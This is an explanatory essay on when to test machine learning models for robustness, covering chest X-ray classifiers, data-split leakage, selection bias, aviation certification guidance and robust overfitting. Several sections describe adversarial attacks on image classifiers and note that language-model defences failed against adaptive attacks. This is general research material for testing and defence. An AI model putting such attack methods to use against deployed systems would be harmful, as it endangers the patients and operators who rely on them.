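# When to test a machine learning model for robustness: during model selection, after training, or throughout

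## Training, choosing and testing a model

Machine learning makes software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a model that recognises pneumonia, a developer collects chest X-rays that already carry a diagnosis and runs a training algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the diagnoses. Such a model often works well on images like the ones it learned from but does badly at another hospital, on a newer machine, or when someone has tampered with the image. A robustness check measures how well performance holds up under such changes. Developers can run one at several points. If they find a weakness early, they can still pick a different model, but at the end they can do little except hold back the release or start again.

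### Three sets of images

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, developed a chest X-ray classifier from raw data and tested it at foreign hospitals. They started with a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with labels for 14 findings mined from the written radiology reports, and divided it into three sets. The training algorithm works only from the training set of 76,491 images. The validation set of 13,795 images is kept out of training and used to choose among candidate models. The test set of 21,834 images is used to estimate how well the finished model will do on new patients of the same kind, and should influence neither training nor model choice.

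Model selection includes choosing among copies of a model saved during training, setting thresholds, and comparing different designs. Training runs in passes over the data, called epochs, and the developer can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass. More training isn't always better, because at some point the model starts to memorise its training images. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks for twelve epochs each and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, which came at epoch seven for one and epoch six for the other. They also used the validation images to set thresholds. The classifier gives every finding a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold is how high that score must be before the software reports the finding, such as fluid in the lungs. In other projects, the candidates differ in architecture or in hyperparameters, the settings that a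 developer fixes before training starts.

A project that makes no such choices does not need a validation set. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier for collapsed lung on the same NIH collection. They did no dedicated tuning and split their images into only a training set and a test set.

Developers need a separate test set because the model that scores best in a comparison does so partly by luck, and its validation score tends to overstate its performance. Luck matters little with only a dozen checkpoints to choose from, and the better of Chapagai and colleagues' networks scored 0.846 on validation and 0.847 on the test. Such close agreement is less likely when a developer compares more candidates. Any further model fitted later also needs separate test data. To build a detector for the classifier's errors,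 the same researchers split their test patients in half, fitted the detector on 3,080 of them and evaluated it on the other 3,081.

Not everyone separates the sets this strictly. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, describes a pipeline in which the model with the lowest test error is usually the one deployed. Choosing a model this way turns the test set into a second validation set and leaves no final test.

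### What counts as robust

Even a very high test score measures performance only on new images of the same kind. Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models* with a pneumonia classifier they deliberately trained on X-rays of sick children and healthy adults. It reached an F1 score of 98.7% on its own test set (F1 combines the share of sick patients found with the share of alarms that are right), but it classified only 3.86% of X-rays of healthy children correctly. The classifier relied on anatomy and body position, which differ between children and adults. The test set had the same flaw as the training set, so the internal evaluation could not reveal the problem.

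Robustness is what that classifier lacked, but the word needs pinning down, because no model is robust to everything. Freiesleben and Grote define it as a relation between a target, the thing that should stay stable, and a modifier, the thing that changes. The target is robust to the modifier if changes in the modifier, within a stated domain, move the target by no more than a stated tolerance. As a formula, the target $T$ is robust with respect to the modifier $M$, in the domain $D_M$ and with tolerance $\alpha_T$, if and only if

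$$d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M .$$

Here $d_T$ is a distance between two values of the target. The $do$ notation comes from the causality literature and means that someone sets the modifier to $m$, rather than finding cases where it happens to be $m$.

Suppose a hospital is about to replace its X-ray machine. The target is the classifier's accuracy, the modifier is the machine, the domain is the list of machines the hospital might buy, and the hospital chooses a tolerance of five percentage points. If accuracy on the old machine is 90%, it has to be between 85% and 95% on every machine on the list. If it falls outside that range on even one machine, it is not robust, however unlikely the hospital is to buy that machine, because the definition counts every machine in the domain equally. Choosing the tolerance means judging what is at stake,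 and Freiesleben and Grote would allow a clinical model a much smaller tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Performance can rise as well as fall when the data change, so the upper limit of 95% is less odd than it looks, although a hospital would sensibly count only losses. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on images from one manufacturer's machines and tested them on another's, then swapped the two. Performance fell substantially in one direction and rose in the other.

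Their experiment also shows why the $do$ intervention is the hard part. Ideally, both machines would X-ray the same patients. In real archives they don't, so Stammel and colleagues matched the two groups of images by pneumonia status and age to avoid mistaking differences between patients for differences between machines. They also trained a generative model to redraw each X-ray as though the other machine had taken it. Across 18 classifiers, the change in score on the redrawn images correlated at 0.93 with the change on real ones. The correlation was 0.30 for sharpening the image, the best of the simple alterations they tried.

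Outside the formula, people mostly treat robustness as a matter of degree, meaning how little performance varies under a stated kind and size of change. Calling a model "robust" without specifying the change is close to meaningless.

### Measuring robustness and improving it

Freiesleben and Grote distinguish testing robustness from improving it, two activities that people easily confuse. Testing robustness means checking whether a fixed model meets a standard, for instance by running it on images from other X-ray devices. Improving robustness means changing how one builds the model. If the classifier fails on the other devices, the developer trains a new one, perhaps with altered backgrounds in the training images.

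That last remedy is a form of data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training examples. Chapagai and colleagues mirrored their training X-rays, rotated them by up to 14.4 degrees, zoomed by up to 10%, shifted them by up to 7% and varied brightness and contrast by up to 15%. The angle and exposure vary while the diagnosis stays the same, so the model is less likely to depend on either.

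Augmentation doesn't measure robustness, though. A developer who has rotated every training image still doesn't know whether the model copes with rotated images. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats augmentation as part of training data and model selection as a separate stage. At selection, a developer can compare candidates trained with rotations, with brightness changes and with neither by scoring them all on the validation set. If that set contains only ordinary images, the scores measure only ordinary accuracy, and the developer can only hope that the chosen model is also robust. To compare robustness, the developer has to change the validation images as well.

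Developers can use the same alteration, such as brightening an image, to augment training data or to test robustness. Stammel and colleagues warn that the usual stress tests can overestimate robustness because they mirror the alterations developers already apply in training.

Augmentation has to come before or during training because it changes what the model learns from. Robustness can be measured as soon as there is a model, even a half-trained checkpoint, so developers can choose when to measure it.

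### New hospitals and deliberate attacks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation means testing on data that differ systematically from the training data. Chapagai and colleagues ran their finished classifiers on X-rays from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi, and scored them by AUROC. This is the probability that the model ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At Stanford, the better network's average AUROC on the eight findings that both sites had labelled fell only slightly, from 0.857 to 0.824. But its sensitivity to edema, the share of real cases it flagged, fell from 0.424 to 0.008, which amounts to one of Stanford's 121 images with edema.

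The classifier still ranked the Stanford images fairly well, with an AUROC above 0.82 for edema, but almost none of the edema cases scored above the threshold that the researchers had tuned on NIH validation data. The model is therefore robust to the move if the target is AUROC with a tolerance of 0.05, but it fails if the target is edema sensitivity, because of the threshold chosen during selection. OOD scores also depend on the new labels as well as the model. In Hanoi, the average AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because panels of five radiologists had labelled those images, which made the labels cleaner.

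A model can also produce too many false positives. The pneumonia classifier in *NeuroPlast* was trained on images of children in Guangzhou. On images from Qatar and Bangladesh, it still detected 99.4% of pneumonia cases, but it also flagged about two in five healthy chests as pneumonia. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%, a drop few hospitals would accept.

Adversarial evaluation tests a model on inputs built to make it fail. Finlayson and colleagues used a method that calculates whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would increase the model's error. It then changes every pixel in the direction that increases the error, reduces the changes if the image differs too much from the original, and repeats these steps. The resulting image can look unchanged to a person. The attacks succeeded against the collapsed-lung classifier and similar classifiers for eye disease and skin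 cancer.

Pixel noise of that sort doesn't look like anything an X-ray department would produce, which is a fair criticism of it as a test. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) instead use an image generator to redraw the X-ray. They leave the generator and the classifier unchanged and adjust only the encoding of a text prompt until the classifier gets the redrawn image wrong. On a single condition, partial lung collapse, the AUROC of the classifiers they attacked fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, about as good as guessing or worse, while clinicians' reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images. When the classifier had to judge many diseases at once, that share was only 73.8%. In the remaining quarter, the attack may have changed the visible disease rather than just causing the classifier to make a mistake.

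Developers can collect OOD images before training a model, but they need a model to generate adversarial images, which are found by searching for inputs that fool it. Images that fool one model often fool others. Adversarial training adds these images, with the correct answers, to the training data to improve the model. Testing on one kind of image can't replace testing on the other. Corso and colleagues scored more than 500 models separately on ordinary accuracy, robustness to shifts, robustness to attacks and two other properties, and found the scores largely independent.

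### Why the split comes before augmentation

Any of these scores can be meaningless if the developer augments the data before splitting it. Suppose a developer makes eight versions of every image by rotating and mirroring it, shuffles them all, and puts 60% in the training set and 20% each in the validation and test sets. The chance that the training set contains no other version of a given test image is about $0.4^7$, or 0.2%. Almost every test image is therefore a near-copy of a training image, and a model that has only memorized the training set will score well.

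Maleki and colleagues trained two classifiers of lung cancer tissue that differed only in whether the data was augmented before or after it was split. Augmenting first inflated the F1 score by 46.0%. Near-copies can end up in different sets even without augmentation. Spreading image patches from the same patient across the sets inflated the score by 21.8%, which is why careful researchers keep all of a patient's patches in the same set.

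*Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?* (Ameen, Badary and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven ways of choosing which data to augment and when, using photographs of bladder tissue. The best accuracy was 99.38%, but it fell to 97.15% after excluding scores from unaugmented test sets and models whose data had been augmented before being split. The gap is much smaller than the one Maleki found, but the task was easy, so accuracy had little room to be inflated.

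More surprisingly, their test accuracy was slightly better when they set the test images aside, augmented all the others, and only then split those into training and validation sets. This put near-copies of training images in the validation set and inflated its scores. It did no apparent harm because they used validation only to decide when to stop training, which depends more on whether the score is rising or falling than on its level. I would not extend the finding to comparisons between models trained with different augmentation, because those depend on the level of the score.

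*MLHNet-Lung*, a study of lung CT images, followed a simple, safe procedure. The researchers split the data first, made 3,900 altered copies from only the 1,300 training originals, and opened the test set only after choosing a checkpoint. It is easy to make the mistake of augmenting the data before splitting them, as Freiesleben and Grote do in their sketch of the pipeline.

### The common order and three positions on it

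*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to setting out the usual sequence. In its summary of earlier research, augmentation belongs to data preparation and adversarial training to the training stage. OOD and adversarial tests are then run on the trained model, and monitoring follows once the model is in use. The summary describes practice and does not argue that testing earlier would be a mistake. Adding the comparison of differently augmented candidate models on ordinary validation data gives the common order: augment, train, choose, and only then test on shifts and attacks.

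One view is that developers should test for robustness only after training and choosing a model, because a test should not influence the model being tested. Another is that they should test for robustness during model selection and choose the model partly by how well it withstands change. A third view is that developers of language models should test for robustness throughout training, which consists of a long first stage on text and several later stages that turn the model into an assistant.

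## The case for testing shifts and attacks only after training

One argument for testing robustness only after training is that a score used to choose a model no longer measures that model impartially, so developers should save their hardest tests for the model they intend to release. Testing attacks earlier raises a separate problem, because attackers target the released model, which doesn't exist until training and selection are over.

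### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose a developer has twenty candidate models, each with a true accuracy of exactly 60% on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals. A model's true accuracy is its accuracy over an endless supply of such images. The developer has only 1,000 of them, scores all twenty models on those, and keeps the one with the highest score.

Luck moves each score a little. For a model with accuracy $p$ and a test of $n$ examples, the typical size of that luck, called the standard error, is

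$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{1000}}\approx 0.0155,$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. A single candidate is as likely to have good luck as bad, so its score is right on average. But the developer keeps the highest score of the twenty, and the highest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the centre. Multiplying 1.87 by 1.55 gives 2.9 points. The winner will look like a 63% model, and on 1,000 fresh images it will most likely drop back to around 60%.

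Three points matter a lot if there is a pass mark. Suppose the hospital requires at least 62%. A single candidate with a true accuracy of 60% reaches that by luck about one time in ten. With twenty independent candidates with the same true accuracy, at least one reaches it almost nine times in ten, and the developer will submit that one.

Collecting 10,000 images reduces the inflation to 0.9 points. Going from twenty candidates to two hundred raises it only from 2.9 to 4.3 points. The inflation is largest when the candidates are equally good. If one model had a true accuracy of 70% and the other nineteen had 60%, the better model would win nearly every time, and its score would be close to its true accuracy.

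The bias shrinks, too, when the candidates make the same errors, as checkpoints of one network or models with the same training images often do. Part of the luck in a score comes from how hard these particular 1,000 images happen to be. If all the candidates fail on the same images, an easy batch raises every score together and a hard batch lowers every score together, so this part of the luck has no influence on who wins. Only the luck that a candidate doesn't share with its rivals can put it on top. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the candidates' scores from one batch of images to the next, the inflation is about

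$$2.9\times\sqrt{1-\rho}\ \text{ points.}$$

At a correlation of 0.75, the bias is half the original figure, or about 1.4 points. At a correlation of 1, all twenty candidates get the same score, so choosing among them adds no bias. The arithmetic therefore gives only the direction of the error and its likely maximum, and the extent to which repeated use biases real tests has to be measured.

Once a developer has used images from an outside hospital to choose a model, that hospital can no longer show how the model does somewhere unfamiliar. Keeping a second set of the hospital's images for the final test stops luck in the selection from inflating the final score, but those images still come from a place that influenced the choice. Had Chapagai and colleagues chosen their network by its score on half of their Stanford images, the other half would still have given a fair estimate for Stanford,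 but of a network picked partly because it suited Stanford. Only Hanoi would have been left to test it at a hospital that played no part in its development. Ordinary images are easy to divide into as many sets as needed, but a developer may have only two or three outside hospitals.

### Attacks need a finished target

An adversarial image is made for a particular model. Finlayson and colleagues fitted their pixel changes to the classifier they attacked, and after more training the same method would have produced different changes. If a developer attacks the sixth checkpoint of a network and the hospital ends up with the seventh, the result applies to a model that nobody will use. The old images may well fool the new model, since attacks often carry over. If they don't, the developer can't tell whether the new model is more robust or the images failed because they were made for a different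 one.

Selecting a model by its score on a stored collection of attacks may favour one that resists only those attacks. The collection gives every candidate identical inputs and makes scores easy to compare, but a real attacker can use other attacks and can study the defence before choosing one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that defences for language models which had looked strong on fixed sets of attacks failed against attacks adapted to them.

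A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this attempt didn't work. The failure is reassuring only if the attack was a serious attempt by people who know how the final defence works. That is a lot of effort to spend on each of twenty candidates when nineteen will be discarded. Owotogbe and colleagues, in their study of robustness auditing, count computing power, running time and infrastructure among the main obstacles to thorough assessment, and warn that the expense can limit how much testing takes place. A developer with a fixed budget can test the chosen model more thoroughly if it doesn't also test the other nineteen.

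They add that failures can come from how the parts of a system interact, not only from the model, so the system to be tested may not be complete until some time after training ends. The missed edema cases at Stanford, for instance, came from a threshold that Chapagai and colleagues set after training, so testing the network alone would not have revealed the problem.

### The order in engineering guidance

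Engineers who write guides to running machine learning projects mostly put the decisive test near the end. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a process for industry based on an older data mining standard. Its six phases are understanding the business and its data, data preparation, modelling, evaluation, deployment and maintenance. Developers augment the data during the preparation phase, for example by rotating an image or turning a sunny street scene into a rainy one.

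The evaluation phase depends on a blind test set, which the developer keeps apart from the training and validation data, uses only for the final evaluation and never gives to a partner company. Studer and colleagues also recommend that separate teams collect the training and test data, using separate procedures. This is a sensible precaution because training and test images can share a flaw, as in Maleki and colleagues' pneumonia experiment, and a second team with its own procedure is less likely to repeat the first team's mistake.

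In the evaluation phase of CRISP-ML(Q), a development process proposed by Studer and colleagues, the developer tests the trained model's robustness, for example by feeding it noisy, wrong or deliberately adversarial inputs. This is roughly the order that defenders of late testing want, but Studer and colleagues also include robustness among six properties for judging models during the earlier modelling phase, alongside accuracy and the computing resources a model needs. They say that some projects may value it above accuracy. The robustness measured later then has to match what was claimed earlier. CRISP-ML(Q) therefore supports a late final test, but not the stricter idea that robustness should play no part in choosing a model. Studer and colleagues also say that they did not design it for safety-critical systems.

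Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) did write for such systems in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, and they separate building a model more sharply from checking it. Their lifecycle has four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Ashmore and colleagues point out that "validation" means something different in software engineering, where it is an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. In machine learning, the development team repeatedly scores the model on validation data during the learning stage to adjust the training, so a good validation score is not independent in that sense.

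The independent evidence comes from the verification stage, where the developer runs the trained model on data produced separately from the training set. This data can include cases that would be unsuitable for training but test a particular requirement. For example, the developer of a model that reads British road signs could test it on signs half hidden by branches. If the error is too high, the developer returns to the learning or data management stage. The developer can also try formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the model has a required property.

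Aviation has the most detailed version. Software engineers often draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and the matching tests coming up the right. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W-shaped process for machine learning, developed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. In the first half of the W, engineers prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second half, they convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the conversion can change how it behaves.

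In the W, developers compare candidate models on validation data during training, and a single trained model goes forward to the test set. Cima and colleagues correct the report from their earlier project because its wording could suggest that the cycle of training and validation was part of the test phase. They allow a developer to run several models on the test set, but say this must be "carefully controlled" so that it doesn't invalidate the guarantees.

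This guidance comes largely from practice, so it is good evidence of how careful engineers organise their work but weaker evidence that testing earlier would do harm.

### What the aviation regulator asks for, before and after training

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) turned the W-shaped development process into a list of numbered objectives in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is guidance for companies that may seek approval for a system, and is not yet binding. One of its objectives shows why a regulator would care so much about an untouched test set.

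EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound, a guarantee that performance in operation will stay within a stated distance of performance during development. In principle, theory can supply one from the training data alone. A classic version states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is smaller than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. Take the 76,491 images that Chapagai and colleagues trained on and suppose that $d$ is 10,000, which is tiny for a modern neural network. The formula then permits a gap of 60 percentage points, which is useless as a guarantee. EASA accepts that bounds of this sort are often too loose for large models without an unreasonable amount of data, and notes that applicants can meanwhile get bounds from a large test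 set, whatever the complexity of the model.

A clean test does far better here. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the score of one fixed model on $n$ untouched examples lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of its true accuracy, again with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, that margin is 4.3 points. The bound also applies to shifted data, as long as the examples are a random sample of the shifted conditions. If the developer tests twenty models, fixed in advance, and wants a guarantee that holds for whichever scores best, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes 40 and the margin widens to 5.8 points. The developer can therefore test several models and keep a guarantee by counting them and accepting a wider margin, which is one way to put "carefully controlled" into practice.

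Issue 02 sets one robustness objective before training and five after it. EASA uses "stability" for small, expected disturbances such as sensor noise and "robustness" for adverse conditions, but both terms describe how little the model's behaviour changes when something else changes.

| When | Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | LM-02 | Choose measures of robustness and stability, and set acceptable levels for them |
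| After training | LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, for instance when training examples or random starting values change |
| After training | LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model across all its intended operating conditions |
| After training | LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions, with extreme cases such as snow and fog, OOD cases and adversarial cases |
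| After conversion for the aircraft | IMP-09 | Verify the stability of the converted model |
| After conversion for the aircraft | IMP-10 | Verify the robustness of the converted model in adverse conditions, with extreme cases and OOD cases |

The particular kinds of test case come from the methods EASA expects applicants to use, not from the objectives themselves. LM-02 also covers other training requirements, such as how the applicant will select the model.

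The applicant therefore sets the pass mark before training and tests the model against it afterwards, which makes it harder to lower the mark after a disappointing result. The objectives for training itself, LM-05 to LM-07, include no robustness measurement. EASA notes there that developers usually select the model with the lowest error on the validation data, although they may prefer a simpler one that still meets the requirements.

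EASA's placement of adversarial cases doesn't fit well with the argument for late testing. They appear under LM-13, which covers the trained model, but not under IMP-10, which covers the converted one. If an attack has to be fitted to the model that people will use, it should be fitted to the converted model. EASA partly covers this gap with another objective, IMP-06, under which applicants verify that the conversion hasn't damaged the properties they had established.

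The objectives in the table come from Issue 02, which dates from March 2024 and was the last issue EASA had finalised by September 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, as "proposed". The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human user present, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. In the September paper, EASA also lists a separate proposal from November 2025 for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which responds to the EU's AI Act.

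### What the auditing study adds

The study by Owotogbe and colleagues looks like the best source on whether the field agrees on this order. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and drew from them 43 requirements for auditing robustness, which means judging whether the evidence supports a specific claim about it. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements. The practitioners agreed in about 81% of the 5,504 ratings, and 41 of the 43 requirements received strong support.

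The practitioners behind that 81% were rating requirements for audits, so the figure doesn't show that they favor testing late. The sequence of stages comes from the study's summary of earlier research. That summary places the construction of test data, such as images with noise, blur or fog, in the data-preparation stage, long before anyone runs the tests. A team that tests late can therefore still have the whole test ready before the first training run. Deciding early what to test also leaves less room to pick conditions that happen to suit the finished model.

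Owotogbe and colleagues note that changes to the data, the model or the conditions of use can make earlier test results less representative, so a developer may have to test again. This supports testing late rather than early, since fewer changes follow, but even results from the day of release can become less representative over time.

### When the last test fails

A developer who tests only after training finds out about failures after having paid for the training. These failures can sometimes be handled without retraining. Chapagai and colleagues' network could still rank the Stanford X-rays, so a new threshold might recover many of the missed edema cases. In aviation, an applicant can set narrower operating conditions for the model than for the system around it, such as stricter weather limits. A model that fails in fog may then be acceptable if nobody relies on it in fog.

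Other failures can't be fixed with a new threshold. Maleki and colleagues' pneumonia classifier had learned to tell children from adults rather than to detect pneumonia, so the developer has to find X-rays of healthy children and train again. Studer and colleagues accept that poor robustness at the evaluation stage can send a project back to modelling or end it. But they recommend checking quality in every phase because errors usually cost more to fix later, when the project has become more complex. This general argument counts against late testing, although their process otherwise suits it.

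Retraining can also mean that the developer needs a new test. EASA warns that going back to correct the data or change the training settings may invalidate the test set, and the applicant then has to create a new independent one. EASA also suggests that developers could add the adversarial inputs they find to the training data and retrain, but a model trained on those inputs has to be tested with new attacks.

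Even with a fresh test set after every failure, a model can still pass by luck. In the earlier example, the pass mark is 62% and the model's true accuracy is 60%. If retraining doesn't change the true accuracy, each attempt has about a one in ten chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is about 40%. A developer who reports only the successful attempt reintroduces the selection bias that late testing was meant to prevent.

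A developer who chose among the twenty candidates by ordinary accuracy alone may also have rejected a model that was robust enough to pass. The final test would not reveal this, because it covers only the chosen model. If the developer has deleted the other nineteen, the only way to recover such a model is to train again.

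## The case for choosing the model by its robustness

Candidate models can tie on ordinary validation images but differ on X-rays from another hospital. Measuring robustness during model selection reveals this difference in time to choose the better model. Testing only the chosen model comes too late for that, and it cannot improve the model if the choice was bad. Choosing the model with the highest stress-test score does inflate that score, but a fresh test can correct it.

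How much this matters depends on how often candidates tie on ordinary data and then come apart when the data change.

### Models that tie until the data change

An epidemic gives a simple example of such a tie. In the standard textbook model, each infected person passes the disease on to $\beta$ people a day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone can still catch it, the number of infected people grows as

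$$I(t)\approx I(0)\,e^{(\beta-1/D)\,t}.$$

Case counts from the early weeks therefore determine only the difference $\beta-1/D$. A disease with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ and one with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$ both grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. They fit the early data equally well, but at its peak the first infects 30% of the population at once and the second less than 5%. A program that fits the model to early data will return one answer or the other depending on where it starts searching.

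D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the epidemic model to introduce underspecification, which they then look for in neural networks. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind used in training. A network with millions of parameters can do equally well on such data in far more ways than an epidemic model with two.

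D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number used to generate a network's starting values and other chance elements of training. The researchers scored each copy on ordinary test photographs, on the same photographs with severe artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a separate set that shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions.

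| Test photographs | Average accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The fifty copies really do differ in their accuracy on pixelated photographs. With 50,000 test images and accuracy near 20%, luck in the choice of images moves a score by only about 0.2 points, too little to explain the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best copy should get about 25% right. About eight copies would pass if the job required 22%, but ordinary accuracy hardly predicts which eight, so a developer who picks the copy with the highest ordinary accuracy and tests only that one would choose one that fails about five times in six.

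The other rows show smaller differences. On ObjectNet, the table's only test set of naturally different photographs, choosing the best of fifty copies would gain about half a point, which is hardly enough to justify fifty training runs. And a model that gets 25% of pixelated photographs right still performs badly on them. Choosing among candidates helps only as much as they differ, which a developer can roughly estimate by training a handful with different seeds.

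Seeds also affected how much language models relied on stereotypes about men and women. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT, then further trained each copy twenty separate times to judge how similar two sentences are. All hundred models agreed well with human judges, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test compared a sentence about someone in a profession, such as a doctor walking, with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. For each profession, the researchers measured how much more similar the model rated the sentence to the woman's version than to the man's, and checked whether that gap tracked the actual share of women in the profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, and had little to do with how well a model matched human judges. A developer could have chosen a less stereotyped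 model with almost no loss of accuracy, but would have needed a test like this one to identify it.

In the case closest to the hospital example, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on that camera than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of test images (287 against 3,712) didn't seem to account for the difference. Two copies had nearly the same calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) on every familiar camera, but quite different calibration on the new one.

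D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers can resolve underspecification by adding criteria for choosing among the tied models. Those criteria have to come from the application, because a model's score on one stress test poorly predicts its score on another. When they retrained a hundred BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the models' rankings mostly differed between tests of spelling errors, irrelevant phrases and misleading word overlap. Selection therefore gets harder with each added requirement. If one candidate in six meets each requirement and the requirements are unrelated, fifty candidates should yield about eight that meet one requirement, one or two that meet two, and probably none that meets three.

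Not every failure comes from a tie between candidates. Maleki and colleagues' pneumonia classifier learned to tell children from adults, and it probably would have done so with another seed too. D'Amour and colleagues treat such mismatches between the training data and the real task as a separate problem. When all the candidates share a flaw, a stress test during selection can still expose it early enough to collect better data, but choosing another candidate won't remove it.

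### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training makes the case for early measurement much stronger, because robustness can get worse within a single training run while training appears to be going well. At each step the algorithm attacks the current model and then adjusts the model to withstand the attack. In symbols, it looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

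where $f_\theta$ is the model with adjustable numbers $\theta$, $x_i$ is a training image with correct answer $y_i$, and $\ell$ measures the error. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ that alters no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, followed this process on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with $\epsilon$ at 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. At epoch 100, the training schedule cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Shortly afterwards, the error on attacked test images dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the error on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust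 overfitting. It was far worse on ImageNet, where continuing to train publicly released models raised the error under attack from 62.7% to 85.5%, with pixel changes half as large.

In ordinary deep learning, performance on test images usually continues to improve until training ends, so keeping the last checkpoint is reasonable. In adversarial training, keeping the last checkpoint can mean losing most of the robustness gained earlier in training. A test after training would show that the model's robustness is poor, but by then the better checkpoint may be gone.

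The remedy is early stopping, which here means keeping the checkpoint that did best under attack on a validation set. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint of another network. The chosen checkpoint had an error of 46.9% on attacked test images, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint of the run, which they could identify only by looking at the test set. Chance alone can move a score on 1,000 images by about 1.6 points. The images were still enough to choose well because neighbouring checkpoints share much of that variation, and training too long raised the error by more than the variation that remained.

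This answers part of the objection that an attack needs a finished target, because an automatic attack can be fitted afresh to every checkpoint. Adversarial training already attacks all 49,000 training images in every epoch, so attacking another 1,000 images after each epoch adds only about 2% to the computation. However, selection, training and the final measurement all used the same kind of attack, so the 46.9% applies to that kind and could be optimistic for a more sophisticated one.

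Early stopping also changed the apparent ranking of training methods. A newer method called TRADES had a reported error of 43.4% under attack, which researchers saw as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training. But that figure came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, with its checkpoint chosen in the same way, reached 42.3% against the same attack. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from the choice of checkpoint. The 43.4% and 42.3% figures both relied on checkpoints chosen using the test set. Rice and colleagues criticise this practice because it leaks information from the test, and they urge researchers to use a separate validation set.

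Data augmentation didn't remove the need to choose a checkpoint. Covering a random square of each training image gave an error of 48.8% at the end of training, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%, both worse than early stopping alone. Adding 500,000 extra images labelled by another model helped a great deal, but the error varied so much between checkpoints that it averaged 47.1% at the end. Early stopping reduced it to 40.2%.

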